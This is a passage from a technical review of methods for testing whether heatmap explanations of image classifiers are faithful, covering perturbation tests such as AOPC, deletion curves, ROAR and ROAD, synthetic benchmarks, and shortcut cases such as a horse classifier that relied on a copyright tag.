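- Pixels with the highest positive relevance first, whether ink or background. The prediction again fell sharply.
- Pixels with relevance closest to zero first. The prediction fell only slowly.
- Pixels with the most negative relevance in the map for a wrong class first. Using the map for "8", an intermediate number of flips made the network read threes as eights. Using the map for "9", fours became a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the prediction for "9" rose only moderately.

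Flipping enough pixels will damage any digit, but the slow decline in the third case suggests that the sharp falls depended on which pixels Bach and colleagues flipped, not just on how many. Still, this is an easy test for a heatmap to pass, since it only compares the map's top pixels with those the same map ranks as irrelevant.

The fourth order tests the map's negative values, which most perturbation tests ignore. In an image of a 3, negative relevance for "8" should mark the pixels that count against an 8, and changing those pixels did turn the 3 into an 8.

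### Replacing regions of a photograph

Flipping works on MNIST because nearly every pixel is close to black or white, but a pixel in a photograph has no obvious opposite. Bach and colleagues point out that a grey box may hide a flower, but it won't hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

Samek and colleagues therefore replaced regions with random colours. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by the heatmap, and replaced them one after another, most relevant first. After 100 steps they had replaced 15.7 per cent of the image. They summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve:

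AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) ⟨ Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) ⟩, for k = 0 to L,

where x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, L is the number of steps, and the angle brackets mean an average over all images. If a score of 8 falls to 4 after one replacement and to 0 after two, the AOPC for that image is (0 + 4 + 8)/3 = 4. A larger value is better.

The test used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet and two scene collections, MIT Places and SUN397. Relevance maps did best on all three, followed by deconvolution. Gradient maps came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than removing pixels in random order.

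For SUN397, Samek and colleagues used a network that other researchers had trained on MIT Places. On test images from MIT Places, its gradient maps did beat a random order, at least over the first steps. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 images lie outside the range of the training data, where the network's gradients are unreliable.

The test also has a more basic problem with gradients, which measure the effect of small changes, because it replaces whole regions with arbitrary colours. For the classifier f = 2a − b + 3c and the image (1, 1, 0), the gradient correctly ranks the black pixel c first, yet blackening c doesn't change the score. A low AOPC is therefore evidence that a map is a poor guide to contributions, not that it gets the sensitivities wrong.

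### Deletion and insertion curves

Many later papers use the deletion and insertion scores, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularised and AHA optimises. Each score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed or added, or the curve's average height. A faithful heatmap should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

The earlier example of a dog's head and body is enough to compute both. The score is 8 with both visible, 6 with only the head, 4 with only the body and 0 with neither. Add a third region, grass, that has no effect. Using scores instead of probabilities, and averaging over the three steps, three possible rankings give:

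| Ranking | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass | 4, 0, 0 | 1.3 | 6, 8, 8 | 7.3 |
| Body, head, grass | 6, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 4, 8, 8 | 6.7 |
| Grass, head, body | 8, 4, 0 | 4.0 | 0, 6, 8 | 4.7 |

The first ranking does best on both measures. But as Schinagl and colleagues note, these areas depend only on the order of the attributions, not their values. The Shapley values for the three regions, (5, 3, 0), get the best possible result, but a map with the values (100, 1, 0) would get the same result.

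A map can also have wrong signs and still get the same area. For f = 2a − b + 3c and an image with three white pixels, the contributions are (2, −1, 3). A map of their absolute values, (2, 1, 3), wrongly shows b as support for the class, but both maps rank the pixels c, a, b and so get the same area. A fourth pixel with no effect would expose the error, because only the map of absolute values would rank b above it.

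A ranking also cannot show how pixels interact. Suppose two white pixels determine a score of 1. In one network either pixel is enough, so removing them one at a time gives scores of 1 and then 0. In another network both are necessary, so the score is 0 after each removal. Within each network, both removal orders give the same area under the curve, so the test gives no reason to prefer one map to another, even though the pixels interact differently in the two networks.

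A good area therefore supports only the claim that removing regions in this order, with this filler, lowers this network's score faster than removing them in the other orders tested.

Another kind of test does use the sizes of the attributions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) describes a measure that alters one pixel at a time, restores it, and then correlates the pixels' attributions with the drop in output from altering each one. In the three-pixel example, the signed map scores 1 and the map of absolute values scores 0.96, so the measure barely detects the wrong sign. Multiplying the whole map by 100 would not change the score. Like occlusion, the measure misses redundant evidence.

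Gomez and Mouchère (2023) explain in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* that the area under the score curve is useless with this one-at-a-time procedure. Hiding only the head, only the body or only the grass gives scores of 4, 6 and 8. These average 6 in any order, so every map gets the same result.

### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar image?

When grey patches cover parts of a photograph, a classifier's score may fall because the evidence has gone or because the image is unlike the whole photographs it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this second effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on whole photographs fell from 76.68 per cent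 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels contained enough information to classify most of the images, but the first network couldn't use it.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), is to train a new network for every test. The tester computes a heatmap for each training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better heatmap method. They ran the test on three collections of photographs, removing between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels and training five networks for each setting.

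Three standard methods, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did worse than a random order and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad was also worse than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better, one that squares the noisy maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

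They also tried the reverse test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. All the methods then scored within a narrow range, so this version was much worse at distinguishing between them.

### A retrained network is a different network

One objection to ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues concede, is that it tests a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or the same information may exist elsewhere in the image. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more of a guide to how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

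An experiment that Hooker and colleagues use to defend retraining seems to support this reply. They made artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of which carried information about the class, and removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held steady until they began removing the informative inputs.

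But every input in these data also contains a share of the same strong noise. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative inputs to cancel the noise in the other 4, which makes them suppressors, like the pixel that recorded only the lighting. The original model's output depends on them, so its accuracy fell for a good reason. A retrained model can do without them because the 4 informative inputs mix signal and noise in different proportions, so it can cancel the noise using those 4 alone. In this case ROAR measured which inputs the task requires rather than which ones the original model used.

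Retraining also lets the new network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give a simple example in which the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The new network can use the hole to tell which side the object was on, so accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad result.

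Rong and colleagues tested how much the shapes of the removed areas reveal by training a network on those shapes alone. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With one heatmap method, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy from the shapes, compared with 85 per cent for complete images.

### A preference for blobs

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR's results depend heavily on whether a heatmap's top pixels are scattered or clumped. They removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of birds and retrained the network each time. The table shows the retrained network's accuracy.

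| Share of image removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Choosing scattered pixels or a rectangle requires no information about the network, but the rectangle scores far better under ROAR. This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that contain much the same information, while removing a rectangle removes those neighbours too.

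Song and colleagues then blurred the heatmaps from several methods before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. A filter that gives each pixel the largest value in its neighbourhood improved the result in 74.

They also prove that a map can score better on ROAR while losing all its information about the network. For example, suppose each image has two random pixels and its label is the value of the first. A method marks the first pixel for some networks and the second for others. Replacing all its maps with a fixed one that always marks the first pixel improves the score, because removing that pixel always destroys the information about the label, even though the map no longer depends on the network.

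Blurring need not make a map less faithful, since it may remove noise from the ranking, as SmoothGrad is supposed to do. But it makes a good ROAR result hard to interpret, and it may partly explain why the two variants that removed whole objects did well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, which both produce smooth maps, did slightly better than the paper's own method until its maps were smooth too.

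### Filling the holes less conspicuously

Rong and colleagues propose ROAD (remove and debias), which makes the removed pixels harder to spot by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the removed pixel gets the value 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, the program solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

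Rong and colleagues compared eight heatmap methods on CIFAR-10, removing either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. One would hope that the two orders would favour the same methods. When they filled the holes with a fixed colour, the two rankings of the methods were unrelated. Interpolation made them agree fairly well. It also made retraining almost unnecessary:

| Rankings compared | Correlation with fixed colour | Correlation with interpolation |
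|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained and not retrained, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and not retrained, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The first row can be explained by the shapes of the holes leaking the class. If they do, accuracy stays high whichever pixels the tester removes. High accuracy counts against a method when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and in its favour when the least relevant are. Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, whose shapes revealed the most, ranked last of four methods in one order and first in the other. With interpolation, it ranked first in both. Leakage can't explain the second row, because a network that hasn't been retrained hasn't learned what the holes mean. The strangeness of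 the images seems a more likely cause.

Skipping the retraining saves a great deal of time. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

Interpolation doesn't remove the bias toward blobs. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring the heatmaps improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons. This is expected because averaging neighbouring pixels restores an isolated pixel quite accurately but can't restore the middle of a large hole.

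### Removing patches from a transformer

With a vision transformer, the tester can remove part of an image without choosing a filler. Patches exchange information only through attention, so if the tester blocks attention to a patch (attention masking), the network computes its output as if the patch weren't there.

The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much the method of removal can matter. Their transformer classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. On 116 test cases, they removed patches in steps of 5 per cent, most relevant first, and measured the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. They tried filling the patches with black, with white and with the lowest intensity in the scan, and they also tried masking attention. The black and white values lay well outside the range of any real scan.

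| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM was barely distinguishable from a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, both were clearly better than random. Grad-CAM's deletion area hardly changes from one column to the next. Most of the difference comes from the random order, because black patches disrupt the network wherever they are. A deletion area therefore means little unless it is compared with the area for a random order.

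Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of the four. It avoids strange pixel values, but it doesn't fully resolve the objection about unfamiliar images, since a classifier trained on complete scans may still behave oddly when most of the patches are missing.

They also tested how much of each method's success came from knowing which class to explain, by averaging its maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which removed about four fifths of its advantage over a random order. Plain last-layer attention, which doesn't use the class, got 0.407, so Grad-CAM was better only when it could use the class. Part of Grad-CAM's loss may have come from using absolute gradients in the averaged maps, which counted evidence against a class as evidence for it. HiResCAM's area hardly rose after the same change, from 0.417 to 0.421.

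The order of the best methods also depended on the measure. Grad-CAM did better than gradient-weighted rollout on insertion (0.637 against 0.621) but slightly worse over the first 30 per cent of deletion. These differences are small for a sample of 116 cases. The classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time, and Poolpol and colleagues don't know whether the ranking would hold for a more accurate one.

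### Do the tests agree?

Since nobody knows the correct heatmap, it is hard to check whether a perturbation test measures faithfulness. It is easier to check whether the test gives consistent results. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed a method for this from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners give the same people similar marks. They treated each image as an examiner that ranks the heatmap methods, and measured agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha:

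α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement that random rankings would produce. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the images agree no more than chance.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics" compared four heatmap methods and an edge detector on CIFAR-10, using AOPC and the correlation measure. It found that these measures can be unreliable for individual heatmaps, which can make rankings of the methods untrustworthy. The measures also didn't appear to capture the same property, and details such as whether removed pixels were filled with the average colour or with random colours could change the results considerably.

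If the test ranks methods differently on different images, the test may be faulty, or one method may really be more faithful on some images and another on others. Either way, a method's average result is weak evidence about how faithful any single heatmap is, which matters to a doctor who has only the heatmap for one scan.

Tests that don't remove pixels can be fairly consistent. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) combined four photographs in a mosaic and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the photographs of the right class. For the network ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all of ImageNet. For a smaller network, VGG-11, it stayed below 0.6. Even a consistent test can reward an unhelpful map, and Fresz and colleagues point out that a map with a single highlighted pixel could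 get a perfect result on theirs. They also found that different measures on the same mosaics usually ranked the methods differently.

Gomez and Mouchère tried to make perturbation tests more consistent by changing the classifier. They trained it on ordinary images as well as masked and blurred ones like those in the tests, so that the altered images would resemble its training data. They report that this and related changes to training can raise alpha significantly, depending on the test, the images and the heatmap methods. Unlike ROAR, this approach uses the same network for the heatmaps and the test. But it can't be used to check heatmaps for a classifier already trained in the normal way.

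Recent pixel-removal tests still rank heatmap methods differently. Trędowicz and colleagues tested the same heatmaps in two ways on a vision transformer called DeiT-III, with higher scores being better in both tests. In the first, they removed the least relevant pixels first, filled them with the average colour and averaged the class probability as pixels were removed. LeGrad scored 63.4 per cent and integrated gradients 44.7. In the second, they kept only the top 10 per cent of pixels and filled in the rest using ROAD's interpolation. Integrated gradients scored 49.6 per cent and LeGrad 27.3.

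The filler may be responsible, but the tests also measure different things. Rong and colleagues suggest that one method may be especially good at identifying irrelevant pixels, in which case perfect agreement between tests wouldn't be desirable. LeGrad may be better at finding the large areas that DeiT-III doesn't need, while integrated gradients may be better at finding a few pixels that are nearly enough on their own.

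## Testing heatmaps where the right answer is known

Perturbation tests don't require knowing the right answer in advance, but their results are hard to interpret because the images have been altered. Many photographs come with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object, but this may not match the parts of the image that the classifier uses. Some researchers therefore build images, and sometimes whole networks, so that they know in advance what the classifier has to use.

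### Boxes and outlines

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compare heatmaps with such annotations using three common scores:

- The pointing game checks whether the map's highest value falls inside the annotated region.
- The energy-based pointing game measures how much of the map's total value falls inside it.
- Overlap, or intersection over union, takes the pixels above half the map's maximum. It divides the area they share with the annotation by the area that the two cover together.

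All three depend on the size of the object. In their photographs, from the public PASCAL VOC collection, the objects fill 44 per cent of the image on average, so even a uniform map puts a large share of its value inside the boxes. Grad-CAM's median share was 71 per cent, only 1.53 times what a uniform map would get. On their brain scans, its median share was 3.4 per cent, or 1.65 times the uniform map's. Overlap also favours diffuse maps when the box is large, because they cover more of it. On the photographs, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had a higher overlap than HiResCAM, although it put less of its value inside the boxes.

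Even after correcting for size, localisation scores can rank an unfaithful map above a faithful one. For the classifier that recognises cows by the pasture around them, a faithful map puts all its value on the grass and gets zero on all three scores. A map that fills in the cow's outline gets the maximum on all three, even though it is made without running the network. A localisation score therefore measures faithfulness only if the network relies on the object alone, and we can't determine from the score whether it does.

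Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suspect that this affected their own results. Two kinds of brain tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, fill similar shares of the scans (3.9 and 4.7 per cent). The heatmaps gave meningiomas 4.2 times as much value as a uniform map would, but gliomas only 1.7 times as much. Meningiomas have sharp edges, while gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue, and the classifier may have used swelling outside the outlined tumour. If so, the glioma maps scored low even though they correctly showed what the classifier used.

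### A grey square in the corner

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) added a shortcut to MNIST to make Decoy MNIST. Every image has a 4 by 4 square in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the square's grey level is 255 − 25y for digit y, so every 0 has a white square (255) and every 7 has a dark grey one (80). In the test images, the grey level is random.

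A small network got 99.6 per cent of the training digits right but only 55 per cent of the test digits. On ordinary MNIST, the same design got 98 per cent right in training and 96 per cent in testing. The drop shows that the network relied on the square. In one published example, it mistook a 7 for a 3, and both the plain gradient and LIME marked the square as the reason. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses a variant with a square in every corner, which lowered accuracy from 98.7 to 72.5 per cent.

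Ross and colleagues then trained the network with a penalty on large gradients inside the squares, and its test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary MNIST. This result is better evidence than the printed maps because it links the gradients inside the squares to the network's reliance on the squares.

However, the right answer is only partly known. An accuracy of 55 per cent is far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so the network also used the digit. The test can reveal that a heatmap misses the square, but not whether its values on the pen strokes are right.

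### A block that contains no information

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested for the opposite error, where a heatmap highlights something the network ignores. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset stacks two blocks. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square with diagonal lines, which is the same for both classes. Either block can be on top.

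The networks were 99.99 per cent accurate, and blackening the block that contained the square changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks relied on the digit. Yet the plain gradient highlighted both blocks, for a convolutional network and a fully connected one.

The gradient also marks places where other images have their digit, which Shah and colleagues call feature leakage. For example, suppose the score for "1" is t + b, where t and b are the evidence in the top and bottom blocks. Each is 1 for a handwritten 1, −1 for a handwritten 0, and 0 if the block has no digit. For an image with a 1 on top and no digit below, the evidence is (1, 0) and the score is 1, but the gradient is (1, 1). The gradient marks the bottom block because a digit there would change the score, even though the empty block contributed nothing.

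They checked this explanation by training new networks on images with the digit always on top. The gradients then highlighted the digit and left the square dark. They also proved a version of the result for an idealised, very wide network with one hidden layer. Its gradient is equally large in every block that could contain the evidence, and zero in blocks that never contain it.

The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, so the mistake lies in a common way of reading it. Shah and colleagues concede that the effect seems natural in hindsight, but warn that a viewer could easily conclude that the square itself mattered. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values wouldn't reliably prevent that mistake, since the square contains ink too.

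Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it, did prevent this. Gradients from networks trained this way highlighted only the digit. A method's faithfulness can therefore depend on how the network was trained, even when its output is read in the same way.

### Pasted objects and reassigned labels

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, moved closer to real photographs. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the ten kinds of object appears in each of the ten kinds of scene, with 100,000 images in all. One network learned to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing each part shows what the two networks use:

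| Images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |

A good method should therefore give the pasted object more attribution for the object network than for the scene network. Yang and Kim compare the two networks because low attribution for the scene network proves little by itself, since a method that always returned zeros would also produce it.

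They could also vary how much an object mattered. When a dog appeared in every bamboo forest but in no other kind of scene, removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent. Removing the dog lowered accuracy only from 95 to 93 per cent when it appeared in all ten kinds of scene, so its attribution should be smaller in that case.

Two further measures use a single network. The first counts how often the pasted object gets less attribution than the part of the scene it covers. The second adds dog-like pixels, adjusted so that the network's scores barely change, and checks whether the attribution there also barely changes.

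Yang and Kim tested Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and gradient times input. Some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant objects, and their ranking depended on the measure used. Summarising this work, Shah and colleagues note that several methods did worse than the plain gradient.

Some of these errors may be debatable. The scene network was slightly more accurate without the objects, so an object may have lowered the score for the correct scene. If so, a map of absolute values should highlight the object.

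*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) makes networks rely on a planted feature by making the rest of the image less predictive of the label. It reassigns the labels at random with chosen probabilities, then adds a local mark that matches the new label, such as a watermark at the top for one class and at the bottom for the other. Suppose there are two equally common classes and 70 per cent of the images keep their original label. A network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most 70 per cent on new images, so one that reaches 95 per cent must be using the watermark. If only 50 per cent of the images keep their original label, the original content doesn't help predict the new label, and any accuracy above chance comes from the watermark.

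Even then, we know only that the network uses some part of the watermark. It might use just one letter, in which case a map that marked only that letter would be right.

### Rendered scenes and hidden shapes

Zhang and colleagues raise this objection against synthetic benchmarks in general, including CLEVR-XAI. In that benchmark, a network answers questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, and the object each question is about is treated as the right answer for the heatmap. They point out that a network could recognise a square by its whole area, its edges or its corners, and that high accuracy doesn't show which it uses.

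FunnyBirds, from 2023, partly avoids the problem by measuring what the network does. It draws cartoon birds from separate parts, such as beaks, wings and tails, and can redraw the same bird with a part missing. The tester compares each part's attribution with the change in the network's score when that part is removed. Redrawing the bird leaves no grey patch or hole in the image but, like occlusion, the test can miss redundant evidence.

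XAI-TRIS, also from 2023, hides small Tetris-like shapes in noise, much as Katakam's small-image tasks do. In some versions, neighbouring pixels share noise, so the background can contain suppressors. Popular methods often did no better than random maps or edge detectors. But the benchmark counts only the shape as correct, so a map would lose points for marking background pixels that the network uses to cancel noise. A low score may therefore reflect the benchmark's definition of importance instead of a fault in the method.

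### Setting the weights by hand

In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues set every weight of a network themselves instead of training it, so they know what it computes. The main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, and its task is to find which of several known colours covers the most pixels.

The network is built from small detectors that recognise one whole number each. For the number N, the detector is

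D(x) = ReLU(G(x, N − 1) − G(x, N)), where G(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)).

For whole numbers, G(x, i) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. A detector for 5 computes G(x, 4) − G(x, 5), which gives 1 − 0 = 1 when x is 5, 1 − 1 = 0 when x is 6, and 0 − 0 = 0 when x is 4. Three detectors, one each for red, green and blue, recognise a colour, and later layers count the pixels that match. Every pixel of a listed colour affects the output equally, and the background has no effect.

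The test compares each map with these known pixels. Precision is the share of the map's attribution that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the average attribution of those pixels, after scaling the map so that its largest value is 1. The F1 score combines the two, and a method fails if its score is below 0.5. For example, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3, F1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.45, so the method fails. Because recall depends on this scaling, one extreme value can lower the recall of an otherwise good map.

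| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Black baseline | Fail |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline of the true background colour | Pass |
| Occlusion | Black filler | Fail |
| Occlusion | Filler of the true background colour | Pass |
| LIME | Superpixels from the Felzenszwalb algorithm | Fail |
| LIME | Superpixels from SAM, a modern segmentation network | Pass |
| DeepSHAP (DeepLIFT combined with Shapley values) | Ignoring signs | Pass |
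| DeepSHAP | Positive and negative values tested separately | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Positive evidence only, with a smoothed answer key | Pass |

The true background was a very dark grey, with a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. Hardly anyone would notice the difference from black, but whether integrated gradients passed the test depended on it. When the baseline is the same grey, background pixels don't differ from it, so they get no attribution.

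DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong, giving opposite signs to neighbouring image pixels of the same colour. This matters to anyone who uses red and blue heatmaps to tell whether a pixel raised or lowered the classifier's score.

Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check perturbation tests. They ranked the heatmap methods by how well they matched the known answer, then measured how well each test's ranking agreed with that one. They repeated this with a version of the network that gives erratic outputs when an image contains an unlisted colour, to imitate how a trained network reacts to unfamiliar images.

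| Perturbation test | Rank correlation with known answer, ordinary network | Rank correlation, network erratic on unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N, which compares summed attributions with changes in output | 0.81 | 0.65 |

This is some of the clearest evidence that unfamiliar images can make a perturbation test unreliable, since nothing else differs between the two networks. Insertion was unreliable even without this effect.

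However, each detector in the network responds only within one brightness level of its target, so its slope is zero almost everywhere on the path that integrated gradients follows. Trained networks probably don't behave like that, and Zhang and colleagues accept that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one.

### A copyright tag and planted triggers

Heatmaps have also exposed a shortcut that nobody planted. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues described a classifier that recognised horses in PASCAL VOC photographs. Relevance maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture as a horse.

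The heatmap pointed to the tag, and editing the images confirmed that the classifier relied on it. The case suited a heatmap well because the tag was small, always in the same place and obviously irrelevant to horses. We can't tell from one success how many shortcuts heatmaps miss.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues planted triggers in an ImageNet network, such as a small emoji that made the network give a chosen wrong label. They ran 16 attribution methods on images that contained the triggers and compared the maps with the output of an edge detector. The methods often failed to pick out the trigger, and many did no better than the edge detector. This task was easier than finding an unknown trigger, because someone searching for one wouldn't already have images that contain it.

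### When the evidence has no location

A shortcut can also be spread over the whole image. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (July 2026), Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues trained detectors to tell real product photographs from AI-generated ones. Their best detector scored 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. But the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, so the detector had mostly learned to recognise the file format.

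Compression affects every part of an image, so even a perfectly faithful heatmap of that detector would have had no tag to highlight. Kuturin and colleagues found the shortcut by converting the files.

The heatmap tests used photographs that an AI tool had edited in one place, with a mask of the region the tool was asked to change. They measured whether blurring the regions each map ranked highest lowered the detector's score more than blurring those ranked highest by a random map. On an early version of the detector, no map did better than random. That version called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, so it had made hardly any detections for the maps to explain.

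They repeated the test on a better detector, trained on images from both classes that had gone through the same final conversion. Twelve of 17 maps then beat the random map on edited photographs, and 8 did on fully generated ones. For 200 edited photographs, the first column of the table shows how much further the score fell than with a random map, and an asterisk marks a clear difference. Region match measures how well the map's ranking separates edited pixels from the rest.

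| Map | Extra fall in score | Region match | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.170 | 0.075 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.037 | 0.462 | 0.560 |
| Edge detector | 0.015 | 0.380 | 0.650 |
| Occlusion | 0.176* | 0.256 | 0.605 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159* | 0.360 | 0.420 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128* | 0.197 | 0.300 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119* | 0.180 | 0.170 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | 0.112 | 0.098 |

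The edge detector scored highest in the pointing game, although it doesn't use the AI-image detector at all, and a blob in the centre matched the edited regions far better than occlusion did. Integrated gradients was barely better than random at finding the edit, yet blurring the regions it ranked highest clearly lowered the AI-image detector's score. Someone choosing a map by its localisation scores could easily have picked one that contained no information about the detector.

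The masks are also an imperfect record of where the images were changed. One editing tool made a median of 34.5 per cent of its changes outside the requested region, compared with about 1 per cent or less for the other two.

Using blur is also a weakness, because occlusion works by blurring too. According to an appendix, the study adopted a more realistic filler, the matching pixels of the unedited original, but the protocol and the reported results used blur. When Kuturin and colleagues replaced blur with the average colour on the early detector, maps based on superpixels went from worse than random to better than random, although neither difference from random was clear. They don't claim to have found a faithful explanation.

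Grad-CAM also did badly on a different detector in *EviDet* (2026). With a good map, deleting the top patches should lower the probability of "fake" more than keeping only those patches. With Grad-CAM's map, deleting them lowered it by 0.176 and keeping only them lowered it by 0.263. For random patches, the falls were 0.054 and 0.062. The detector was therefore nearly as confident with only a random selection of patches as with only the rest, which fits the idea that its evidence was spread over many parts of the image.

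### Do these results carry over to ordinary photographs?

A planted square has sharp edges and can be enough to determine the label. In an ordinary photograph, a dog's breed may show in its fur, ears and outline, and each may be partly redundant. Whether a method finds the square may therefore not predict how well it does on the dog.

Zhang and colleagues reply that people offer these methods as suitable for any network of a certain kind. Formally, this claim means that a method's faithfulness is above some threshold for every network of that kind, so one network where it falls below the threshold refutes the claim. On this view, failing an easy test counts against a method, but passing one does not establish that the method is faithful for other networks.

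The logic is sound, but few users need a method that works on every network. A failure should worry users more if its cause is likely to be present in their own network. Integrated gradients with a black baseline fails because of its formula, so the failure could recur wherever black is the wrong choice. A failure caused by unusually narrow colour detectors might not recur in other networks.

Some evidence for feature leakage comes from photographs. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of their gradient, kept only the highest or the lowest, and trained new networks on what was left. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, when they kept less than 40 per cent of the pixels, the new networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients. When the gradients came from adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful, as the BlockMNIST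 results would suggest. This agreement isn't conclusive, because scattered pixels preserve more of a photograph than clumped ones, and the pixels with large gradients may have been more or less scattered than those with small gradients.

Rankings of methods seem much less likely to carry over to another classifier. When Kuturin and colleagues changed only the detector, their maps went from no successes to twelve, even though the two detectors had learned from nearly the same photographs. To find out whether a method suits their own classifier, users would probably learn more by planting a mark in their training images, retraining the classifier and checking that it relies on the mark before looking at any heatmaps.

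## Asking people to rate heatmaps and comparing them with human attention

Planting a mark in the training images requires retraining the classifier. It is much easier to ask people what they think of a heatmap, or to record where they look in an image and compare that with the map. These two methods measure plausibility, but participants answer different questions in different studies, and some of those questions aren't about the heatmap.

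### Ratings of sufficiency and trust

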